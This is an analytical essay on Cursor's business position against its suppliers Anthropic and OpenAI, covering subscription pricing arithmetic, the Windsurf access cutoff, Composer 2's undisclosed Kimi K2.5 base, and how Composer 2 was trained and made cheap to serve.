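Composer 2 can have contributed only a little to the recovery that TechCrunch described, because reports of a positive margin appeared only about a month after its release. TechCrunch dates the improvement from the introduction of Composer the previous autumn, so most of the gain from Cursor's own models probably came from Composer 1 and Composer 1.5. Composer 2's lower list price could improve the margin only if it led subscribers to use Composer instead of Claude or a GPT model.

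## Competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while buying from them

Anthropic sells its own coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI sells one called Codex. Both include their agents in flat monthly subscriptions, so they were competing for the individual developers whose heavy use was costing Cursor money.

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, a Business Insider profile by Goel and Rollet (2026), reports that Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's leaders that Claude Code was more a research effort than a major commercial push. A year after its release, Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about half a billion more than Cursor. OpenAI's Codex reached $1 billion in January 2026, according to Asplund.

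Many developers used several of these tools. All six developers and founders who spoke to Fortune for Garfinkle's *Cursor's crossroads* (2026) combined Cursor, Claude Code, Codex or others. Cursor was known for its editor and Claude Code for taking over whole tasks. But Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, told Garfinkle that 95% of Cursor's users already used agents, so the products overlapped most in agent work, which consumes the most tokens.

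### Why a supplier can offer more for the same fee

As Garfinkle puts it, Cursor effectively pays retail for models that Anthropic gets wholesale. Suppose a developer pays a flat fee of F dollars a month and uses tokens worth L dollars at list price. A reseller that pays list price keeps F − L. The model's maker pays only its serving cost, which is some fraction k of the list price, and keeps

F − k × L.

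Anthropic doesn't publish k, so the table tries two values with a fee of $200.

| Monthly usage at list price | Reseller keeps | Supplier keeps, k = 0.1 | Supplier keeps, k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $180 | $140 |
| $1,200 | −$1,000 | $80 | −$160 |
| $5,000 | −$4,800 | −$300 | −$1,300 |

The reseller starts losing money once a developer uses more than $200 of tokens, while the supplier doesn't lose money until usage passes $2,000 if k is 0.1, or about $670 if k is 0.3.

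Light users widen the gap further. If nine subscribers use $200 of tokens each and the tenth uses $5,000, the ten pay $2,000 in total for tokens that list at $6,800. The reseller loses $4,800. The supplier makes $1,320 at the lower serving cost and roughly breaks even at the higher one. The supplier can therefore, without selling below cost overall, offer a plan that no reseller could match.

In spring 2026, Cursor's $200 plan included $400 worth of usage on outside models. If the most widely quoted estimate is right, Anthropic's $200 plan allowed up to $5,000 of usage.

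### Where the $5,000 figure comes from

The Decoder's article on the release of Composer 2 attributes the $5,000 estimate to Cursor. Its earlier report, *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, is more careful. Forbes had published two figures. Cursor's internal analysis in 2025 found that a $200 Claude Code subscription could use up to $2,000 of compute a month. The $5,000 figure came later, from a different person who had seen analyses of "the company's compute spend patterns". It isn't clear from the wording whose analyses these were, so only the $2,000 figure can be confidently attributed to Cursor.

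Forbes used the word "compute", which suggests what Anthropic spends on running the model. Alderson argues in *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic $5k per Claude Code user* that Forbes's sources had confused this cost with the list price. He points to companies that charge about a tenth of Opus 4.6's price to run open-weight models he believes are similar in size. Kimi K2.5, for instance, was available at $0.45 for input and $2.25 for output. On that basis, tokens with a list price of $5,000 would cost Anthropic about $500 to serve.

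The number of tokens also suggests that the $5,000 is measured at list price. The session with 95% of its input cached uses about 2 million tokens and costs $2.83 with Opus 4.6. At that price, $5,000 a month would cover about 1,770 such sessions, or 120 million tokens a day. That is extreme but possible for someone running several agents. Alderson mentions a user who claimed 150 to 200 million a day. If the $5,000 were serving cost, and serving cost were a tenth of list price, the subscriber would have to use 1.2 billion tokens a day.

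Other estimates of the plans' value at list price are similar. Willison measured a month of his own use at $1,200 of tokens on a $100 Claude plan and $980 on a $100 OpenAI plan (*I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, 2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests subscription limits, put the $200 Claude plan at $8,000 of tokens in June 2026.

Alderson's estimate of the serving cost is less certain than his reading of the $5,000. It assumes that Opus 4.6 is about as large as Kimi K2.5, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of its models. His price comparison does apply to a coding agent's mix of tokens. At the rates he quotes for Kimi, the cached session would cost about $0.29, or 10% of the Opus price. At Moonshot AI's own rates, it would cost 14% of the Opus price.

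*Anthropic Is Bleeding Out*, from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, argues the opposite, that Anthropic very likely loses money on every Claude Code customer. Its evidence is usage that subscribers measured with a tool called ccusage and chose to post online, and it acknowledges that these subscribers may not be representative. Willison used the same tool to calculate what his tokens would have cost through the API, so these figures are also list prices and don't show a loss by themselves.

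Even Alderson thinks Anthropic loses about $300 a month on a subscriber who uses the full $5,000. The disagreement is over the typical subscriber, who uses far less. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits, it said they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Its documentation page *Manage costs effectively* gives an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month across business customers. People who pay per token may use less than they would on a flat rate, but a reseller could just about cover that average with a $200 fee. It couldn't afford to serve heavy users, who had the most to gain from Claude Code's flat rate.

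When computing capacity is short, a subscription also costs Anthropic more than the serving cost, because Anthropic could have sold the same capacity to an API customer at list price. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes months of shortages in early 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold. During such a shortage, a subscriber who uses $5,000 of tokens on a $200 plan could cost Anthropic several thousand dollars in lost sales.

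Cursor would have paid about $5,000 a month to give one developer as much Opus 4.6 as the heaviest Claude Code users got, regardless of Anthropic's own costs.

### What happened to the cheap plans

Businesses lost most of the subsidy. According to Willison, Anthropic moved its Enterprise plan to $20 per seat plus API prices for all usage, and OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company made the change in November 2025, but existing customers found out only when they renewed. Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* dates the announcement to May 2026 and says Anthropic also dropped its usual API discounts of 10% to 15%.

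This removed much of Cursor's disadvantage with large customers. A company buying Claude through Cursor's $40 business seat now paid $20 more per seat than it would have paid Anthropic, and the two companies' usage rates were similar.

Individual plans stayed generous. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits in May 2026, after renting a data centre from SpaceX, and a week later raised the weekly limits by 50% for what it said would be two months. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the end of the weekly increase three times, then replaced it in September with a permanent increase of 25%. This cut weekly limits by 17%, from 150% to 125% of their level before May. Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens the limit represents, just as Cursor didn't for its Composer allowance.

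Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) report in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* that OpenAI halved the usage included in its $200 plan. They still called both companies' plans heavily subsidised in October. They roughly estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up more than 40% of the computing it uses to serve customers. At those shares, subscriptions bring in about a sixth as much revenue per unit of computing as the rest of its business.

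One venture capitalist told Garfinkle that Anthropic was "trying to drown out Cursor". Megalaa and colleagues instead attribute the low prices to OpenAI and Anthropic competing for each other's subscribers. They write that generous resets of Codex's limits forced Anthropic to withdraw several planned cuts. That competition would have hurt Cursor even if neither company had Cursor in mind.

### Windsurf and the risk of losing Claude

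Cursor also had reason to worry about losing access to its suppliers' models altogether. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of its models from Windsurf, a smaller Cursor competitor with annualised revenue of about $100 million.

In early May 2025, news reports said that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. About four weeks later, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity (*Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025, now on the website of its later owner, Cognition).

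Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said at a conference, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned limited computing resources. TechTalks' *Did Anthropic make a billion-dollar mistake by cutting off Windsurf from Claude?* (2025) suggests that Anthropic also wanted to keep OpenAI from collecting Claude's answers through Windsurf and training its own models on them.

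Windsurf bought some capacity from other providers, but not enough. It removed the Claude 3 models for free and trial users unless they supplied their own Anthropic account key, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper by Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), cites press reports that some frustrated users left for competitors.

OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and on 14 July Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying Windsurf. Two days later, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* (Blumberg, 2025) reports that Windsurf had never had this access before.

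Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also had a competitive reason to cut Windsurf off, since Windsurf competed with Claude Code. But Anthropic supplied Windsurf under Cognition's ownership, even though Cognition's Devin also competes with Claude Code, which fits Kaplan's explanation better. The lesson for Cursor was that its access to Anthropic's models could depend on who owned the company.

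That was relevant to Cursor because OpenAI was an early investor and had once tried to buy the company, Dotan reported. Cursor's executives were already worried about depending on Anthropic, and Goel and Rollet reported that the Windsurf episode was one reason. In January 2026, Anthropic also stopped developers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor. Cursor kept its own access to Claude but could no longer sell it to every customer it chose.

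A supplier can also make access more expensive without ending it. MBI Deep Dives' *Cursor's Conundrum* quotes a commentator who says that, a few weeks before Cursor changed its pricing plans in June 2025, Anthropic began asking companies to pay in advance for guaranteed capacity and raised the price of caching. The commentator implies that Anthropic's changes led to Cursor's, though the timing is the only evidence given.

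### What the suppliers stood to lose

Anthropic had good reason to keep selling to Cursor. In August 2025, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annualised revenue, according to a VentureBeat report that Willison cites. An employee told Goel and Rollet that Cursor alone had once brought in 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. If so, it must have been before August 2025, because 40% of $4 billion is $1.6 billion, more than the two customers' combined total.

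Cursor's users were also more profitable for Anthropic than its own subscribers, if Cursor paid list price and serving cost was a tenth of it. A developer who used $400 of Claude through Cursor earned Anthropic $360 after serving cost, compared with $160 for the same usage on Anthropic's $200 plan. Anthropic gave up some profit each time a developer switched from Cursor to its plan, but gained a customer whom Cursor could no longer move to another company's model.

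In August 2025, Michael Truell appeared on OpenAI's livestream for the GPT-5 release and said that Cursor would make GPT-5 its default model in place of Claude. The Information, in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, took this as a sign that makers of popular apps were gaining influence over their suppliers. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly holding their prices steady, so any influence Cursor had gained had not noticeably lowered list prices.

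Cursor's leverage as a large customer probably weakened as Anthropic grew. Willison repeats a rumour that Anthropic would take in $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Cursor's entire revenue was then running at about $1 billion a quarter, so it would have supplied less than a tenth of Anthropic's even if it had spent every dollar there. Being a large customer doesn't guarantee supply either. OpenAI later gave notice that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, despite expecting more than $1 billion a year from the company.

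### Why Cursor said it needed its own model

Truell said on Lenny's Podcast that Cursor's founders "definitely didn't expect" to develop any models of their own. By the time of the interview, he said, "every magic moment in Cursor" involved a custom model in some way.

On 5 January 2026, about ten weeks before Cursor released Composer 2, Truell told the whole company that it needed to build its own model. One employee described the meeting to Goel and Rollet as an "emergency". Staff were to cancel unnecessary meetings and be ready to change teams. Cursor then began a long comparison of its prices with those of Claude Code and Codex, and its executives decided to invest more in their own model to rely less on suppliers and gain control over pricing. Cursor had released Composer 1 more than two months before the meeting, so the meeting sped up an existing plan.

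In public, Cursor gave more technical reasons. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, compares a model to a storage drive, which can hold only so much. Cursor wanted to use all of that capacity for software engineering inside Cursor, which would also let it serve a smaller and cheaper model. Cassano was answering a question about how existential the project was, and he didn't mention Anthropic or OpenAI as a threat. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, made the same argument to Bloomberg, saying that Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes."

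In an interview on Anthropic's website, *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, Truell credits Anthropic with a commitment to being "a platform that folks can build lasting businesses on top of". Cursor still needed Claude, so he could hardly have said otherwise there. The employees' accounts are anonymous, but they fit what Cursor did better than his praise does.

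### Whether another strategy would have worked

Cursor tried raising prices or metering usage more strictly, with individuals in 2025 and with businesses in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, relays The Information's reporting on contract renewals. An IT consulting firm had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licences. Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage and settled for $250,000, which raised the monthly price per licence from $21 to $26 instead of $156. The drug company Sanofi faced a renewal price about five times higher than the year before, and its chief digital officer said he might not renew because he got a better deal with Claude Code.

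The consulting firm expected to spend at least $10 million with Anthropic that year, up from almost nothing, so it was clearly willing to pay for AI coding, but not through Cursor. The few customers who complained to a reporter may not be typical, but they show how hard it was for Cursor to raise prices while Anthropic, its supplier, was selling to the same customers.

A negotiated discount would have helped Cursor significantly, but not enough to make it competitive with Claude Code for heavy users. Forrester describes discounts of 10% to 15%, which give some idea of what was realistic. If all of Cursor's direct costs had been supplier bills, 15% off would have improved its gross margin from −23% to about −5%, but $5,000 of tokens would still have cost $4,250. To match a supplier whose serving cost is a tenth of list price, Cursor would have needed a 90% discount.

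The most serious alternative was to use unmodified open-weight models for easy work, because Kimi K2.5 cost about as much to run as Composer 2 and needed no further training. Cursor could have sent simple requests to Kimi through Auto and kept Claude for the rest. It did offer Kimi, and people familiar with its finances attributed part of its better margin to cheaper outside models.

But anyone could offer Kimi. According to Constantin, companies were using free, open-source harnesses by July 2026 to cut their AI coding bills by as much as 97%. A customer that can do its own routing has less reason to pay Cursor for it. Alderson observes that developers wanted Anthropic's models even inside Cursor.

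Cassano argues for training on the grounds that some of Cursor's tools are hard to describe to a model in a prompt, and that practice in the harness teaches it how to use them. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for the training, says every company building AI applications should expect to train models eventually. Fireworks sells that service, so his advice deserves some caution. Cursor could test Cassano's narrower claim by comparing the trained model with its base.

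Cursor could have stopped competing on models and become a neutral marketplace, charging a small fee for access to all of them. The developers Garfinkle spoke to were already mixing tools, so there was probably demand for one place to do it. But a 5% fee on a developer who used $200 of tokens a month would have brought in only $10, half the price of Cursor's Pro plan.

A marketplace also needs every supplier to keep supplying it. Windsurf offered models from all the main companies and recommended Claude to its users, but still lost access to it. Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law that would forbid model providers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in price or access. It would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. The law would also cover a provider's own products, so it might have limited how far Claude Code could undercut a reseller. In March 2026 this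 was only a proposal, so Cursor could not rely on it.

Cursor combined these strategies with a model of its own. It metered outside models, offered Kimi and kept selling Claude and GPT models. Composer gave Cursor something developers could not buy from Anthropic or OpenAI, at a cost close to Kimi's. It protected Cursor less well against losing Claude, because subscribers who insisted on Claude would still have left. Composer also depended on Moonshot AI for its base model, but Moonshot could not take back parameters it had already published.

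## Starting from Kimi K2.5 instead of training from scratch

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and Cursor released Composer 2 only 51 days later. Cursor could move that fast because Moonshot had already done the pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens.

### What Cursor avoided

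Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small part of the model selects which ones to run, in this case eight of 384. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15 trillion tokens of text, then trained that model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images to make K2.5.

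A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. That gives

6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

If a GPU (the type of chip that trains these models) manages 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and rents for $4 an hour, 10,000 of them would finish in about a week, for $6.4 million. Both assumptions are round numbers, and the total leaves out salaries, failed runs and experiments before the final run. Still, Cursor's revenue was around $167 million a month by then, so it could probably have paid several times as much.

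Time was the tighter constraint. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor worked "from the top down". It learned to do reinforcement learning first, with Composer 1, and added continued pretraining with Composer 2. Learning to pretrain first would have delayed every later stage and left Cursor with no model to sell in the meantime. Michael Truell had told staff in January that the company needed its own model, so a long delay was unattractive.

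### Choosing among the open models

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* compares Kimi K2.5 with two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. Cursor used three tests:

- Coding knowledge. Cursor looked for moments when an earlier Composer had to read a library's source code or search the web, and turned what it found into questions. It calls this test FreshBench.
- State tracking. The model has to write out a file as it stands after a long series of edits. The score is the average distance in characters from the right answer.
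- Prediction of Cursor's own code. The model reads Cursor's private codebase and assigns a probability to each next token. The score is −Σ log p(token | preceding text), which falls as the predictions improve. No candidate should have seen this code in training.

| Model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Code prediction (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
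| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek scored best on two of the three tests. This is hard to reconcile with Aman Sanger's statement, the day after the release, that Cursor had evaluated many base models "on perplexity-based evals" and that Kimi was the strongest (Sanger, 2026). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and on the only published test of it, DeepSeek's score was 15% lower than Kimi's. Sanger may have meant other tests, but Cursor hasn't published them.

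Cursor says it chose Kimi for its generally strong results and other considerations, including how efficiently it ran on Cursor's infrastructure, but gives no efficiency figures. Efficiency could easily have outweighed DeepSeek's lead in state tracking, because Cursor meant to sell the model cheaply. The state-tracking test also seems a weak guide to coding ability, since GPT-5.4 scored 103 on it, worse than all three candidates.

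Cursor deliberately ignored tests of how well the candidate models worked as agents. It found that reinforcement learning changes those abilities so much that earlier scores are poor predictors of the finished model's performance.

American developers offered fewer open-weight options. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* calls Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, severely lacking. Meta had also delayed the largest one indefinitely. The table gives the sizes of Kimi and some other open-weight models available by March 2026.

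| Model | Developer | Parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba (China) | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax (China) | 230 billion | 10 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia (US) | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 120 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Gemma 3 | Google (US) | 27 billion | 27 billion |

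Nemotron 3 Super came out only eight days before Composer 2, too late to be its base. VentureBeat also argues that OpenAI's open models tend to lose abilities under heavy reinforcement learning, but its only evidence is their reputation among developers. Size is a more convincing reason to prefer Kimi, which used six times as many parameters per token as gpt-oss-120b.

### How the base became public

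In its launch post of 19 March, Cursor credited Composer 2's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", which gave it "a far stronger base". A careful reader could have guessed that Composer 2 was built on an earlier model, but Cursor didn't name it.

VentureBeat reports that within hours, a developer called Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy, a program that records requests as it passes them on. One request contained the model identifier `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", which was right about the base model but left out the continued pretraining. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, and it soon did the same for Composer 2.

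An update in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees. VentureBeat's account is more likely to be correct, because it describes the method of discovery and Cursor's first public reply linked to Fynn's post.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, posted that reply on 20 March. In the post, which Sanger shared, Robinson confirmed that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base" but didn't name Kimi either. Moonshot named Kimi in a message congratulating Cursor. Sanger then quoted that message, said that not mentioning Kimi from the start was "a miss", and promised to do better with the next model.

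Cursor became more open after that. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush names Kimi K2.5 and thanks its developers. Cursor also added a link to the report to its launch post, though the post still didn't contain the word Kimi. When Composer 2.5 came out in May, Handy AI's *Model Drop* could report the same day that the new model had the same base.

It is hard to believe that Cursor just forgot, because the question had come up five months earlier with Composer 1, when Willison noticed that Cursor hadn't said whether it had started from an existing model. Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, was answering questions on the forum Hacker News at the time and, in Willison's view, evaded this one. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* covered the suspicion that both companies had used Chinese models.

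### The attribution clause and Fireworks

Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 under the very permissive MIT licence, with one added condition. According to a Hacker News commenter who quotes it, any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5'" in its user interface. The condition also covers derivative works, so it still applies after further training.

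Cursor's revenue was about eight times the threshold, and it presented the model to users as Composer 2. If Cursor had only the public licence, it was probably in breach.

Cursor answered that it had other terms. Robinson wrote that the company was following the licence, and The Decoder reports that the commercial licence ran through Fireworks AI, which had hosted the model during training. Moonshot also said, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks' platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

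A copyright owner can offer a customer different terms from the public ones, so Moonshot may have waived the display condition for Fireworks' customers. But Moonshot's statement doesn't mention the condition, and could mean only that Fireworks had permission to host Kimi and sell training on it, as it did for other customers. The contract is private, so either reading is possible. The difference probably mattered little, because Moonshot was the company entitled to complain and it had just publicly congratulated Cursor.

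### Ordinary practice, silence and Chinese origin

Few critics objected to the use of an open model itself. The Decoder calls it common practice and often the smarter path. It argues that Cursor should have advertised the choice, because a small team that could match billion-dollar models by training a free one further would have embarrassed Anthropic and OpenAI. The investor Tunguz calls the choice practical, since the best open model happened to be Chinese. Moonshot said this was the kind of use it wanted to support.

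Cursor's silence about starting from Kimi K2.5 is harder to defend. VentureBeat suggests Cursor may have kept quiet because its valuation of nearly $30 billion rested on its being an AI research company, and because some government and business customers are wary of Chinese technology. If the second reason played a part, Cursor withheld the model's origin from the customers who most wanted to know it.

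On 29 April 2026, two Republican-led House committees wrote to Cursor and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models. The committees asked why the companies chose these models and what contact they had with the developers, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) lists the concerns as data access, supply chains and model behaviour.

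Data access is the weakest of these in Cursor's case. Running published parameters doesn't send data to their developer. Cursor could choose where to run them, and during training it ran the model in the US and Europe.

A more serious worry is that the base model might have learned to write insecure code in certain circumstances. Neither Cursor nor its customers could check the data Moonshot had trained it on. One of the letters, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that politically sensitive terms made Chinese models more likely to produce insecure code. That is a reason to test Composer 2 for the same fault, but not evidence that it has it. Cursor's further training could have weakened the tendency or left it unchanged.

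The committees also raised distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The House China Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) accepts that this can be legitimate but objects to developers who collect the answers through fraudulent accounts. If a base model had gained some of its skill that way, American companies building on it would benefit too, and this might harm their own suppliers.

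### What "a quarter of the compute" counts

Robinson also wrote that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model. The Decoder reported this as a quarter of the pretraining, but Robinson was comparing all the computing that went into Kimi with all the computing Cursor did afterwards, including reinforcement learning.

The claim is plausible. If training Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, Cursor would have used three times as many, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵. At the speed assumed earlier, about 4,000 GPUs could do that in the 51 days between the two releases, and Cassano says Cursor has tens of thousands. If the claim is right, starting from Kimi saved Cursor only about a quarter of the computing in the final model, which is another reason to think that time mattered more than money.

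Robinson didn't explain how Cursor had calculated the share. If the base figure covered only the second 15 trillion tokens, which turned K2 into K2.5, adding the first 15 trillion would raise Kimi's share from 25% to 40%. The share could also differ depending on whether it was measured in operations, GPU hours or dollars, because Cursor did much of its training with low-precision arithmetic on new Nvidia chips, which perform more operations per hour.

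Handy AI puts Cursor's own share of the computing for Composer 2.5 at 85%. If Cursor counted the base model the same way for Composer 2 and 2.5, its own computing nearly doubled, from 3 to 5.7 times Kimi's.

None of this shows how much of Composer 2's ability came from Cursor, because a later training stage can depend completely on an earlier one even if it uses far more computing. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did in its successful attempts, so it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Kimi K2.5 could already write code and use tools.

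Cursor's own research also supports this. Rush writes that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent after reinforcement learning. Fireworks AI, which sells this kind of later training, says it produced most of the gains, but any gain over Kimi had to come from that training. Composer 2 scored far above Kimi on CursorBench, but barely above the score Moonshot reported for Kimi on one public test. To separate Kimi's contribution from that of the later training, Cursor would have to give another large base model the same training, and it has published no such experiment.

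Robinson's figure does answer Fynn's "just". Composer 2 was a heavily retrained model, and Cursor had not simply put a new name on Kimi.

### In what sense the model was Cursor's own

Asked why Cursor didn't pretrain, Cassano said he hoped the next versions would be "our own model instead of basing it off an open source base". He was using "our own model" more strictly than Cursor's marketing did, in a sense that excludes Composer 2 because it started from Kimi K2.5.

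By a commercial standard, Cursor built its own model. It adjusted all of the model's parameters on its own training cluster, kept the results and sent updated copies to Fireworks. It decided what the model should be good at, when to release it and what to charge. No supplier could raise the price per token or stop selling the model to Cursor, as Anthropic had done to Windsurf. Fireworks was also a supplier, but it was easier to replace because other companies can run an open-weight model. However, if Cursor's exemption from the licence's display condition came from Fireworks' contract, Cursor might have had to show Kimi's name after moving to another host.

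Cursor had no say in Kimi's design or training data, and could not have repeated Moonshot's work. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry, Moonshot published the finished model but not the training code or the parameters from before the final stages of training.

Cursor also depended on another lab to publish a better base model. Moonshot did so in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but on stricter terms. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million over any twelve months need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. The limit also counts affiliated companies. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, sells access to its Grok models, so after the purchase Cursor would probably have needed Moonshot's agreement to build a Composer model on K3.

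## How Composer 2 was trained and made cheap to run

The cost of running an agent on a task depends on how many tokens it uses and how much each one costs to process. The cost per token depends mainly on the model's size, which Cursor inherited from Kimi K2.5, and on how efficiently the hardware runs it. Training could make the model good enough for programmers to accept in place of a more expensive one, and teach it to finish tasks in fewer tokens.

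The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes two stages of training. The model first learned more about code through continued pretraining, and was then trained to work as an agent through reinforcement learning.

### What the mixture of experts saves

Kimi K2.5's mixture-of-experts design lowers serving cost by using only 32 billion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or about 64 billion in total. Using all the parameters would take about 2.1 trillion, 32 times as many.

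The design reduces the arithmetic per token but not the memory required. The next token might need any of the experts, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded, which takes several GPUs even for a single user. With many users at once, different tokens keep different experts busy, and the cost of the memory is spread over more tokens. Cursor had more than a million daily users, so it could benefit from this. A company running the same model for a small team would pay far more per token.

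Kimi also stores the text it has already processed in compressed form, using a technique called multi-head latent attention. This suits agents because their histories get long. Cursor inherited both savings from Moonshot.

### Continued pretraining on code

The first stage of Cursor's own training raised quality and left the cost per token alone.

Cursor used most of the computing in this stage to train on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens, and the stage ended with a brief round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of completed coding tasks. Training on long sequences takes a lot of computing because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so it makes sense to leave them until late.

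Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model picks up code libraries and common patterns at this point, along with some general knowledge from web pages. It learns to write code but not to tell whether the code is correct.

To test whether better prediction leads to a better agent, Cursor experimented with a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters. It made three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning run. Versions with lower prediction loss (a measure of how poorly they predicted text) earned higher rewards after a fixed number of steps.

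Three versions of one small model are not much evidence, and a longer reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result gave Cursor a reason to pay for this stage. For Composer 2, loss on Cursor's private code kept falling throughout the run, by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training. Cursor hasn't published a version of Composer 2 that skipped the stage, so we don't know how much the stage contributed to the final improvement.

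### Extra layers that speed up output

A language model normally produces one token per pass through its layers. For each pass, the GPUs have to read the active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Cursor therefore added small layers that predict several tokens ahead, a method called multi-token prediction. The main model checks these predictions in a single pass and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. This technique, called speculative decoding, speeds up output without changing its quality, because the main model checks the predicted tokens before they are used.

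Suppose the extra layers guess m tokens ahead, and the main model accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others. One pass then produces on average

(1 − a^(m+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With three guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is almost three tokens per pass. At 50% it is fewer than two. Cursor hasn't published its acceptance rate or the speed-up it achieved.

The extra layers started from random values. Cursor trained them to match the main model's full set of probabilities for each token, which carries more information than the single token that came next in the training text. It trained them on the same code-heavy data as the main model. Because code is repetitive, the layers probably predict tokens well in coding, Cursor's main use.

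How much money this saves depends on how busy the GPUs are. Checking a wrong guess wastes arithmetic, and on a fully loaded GPU that arithmetic could have served another user.

### Many attempts at the same task

Reinforcement learning was mainly a way of raising quality. For each task, Cursor had the model make several separate attempts, each of them a complete agent session. Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI mentioned sessions of about 50 turns and groups of 16 or 128 attempts as examples. Cursor scored each attempt and compared it with the others:

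advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − (average r for the group)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts get +0.75 and the failures −0.25. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. As training went on, Cursor chose harder tasks more often, judging difficulty partly by how many turns and how much reasoning attempts had taken.

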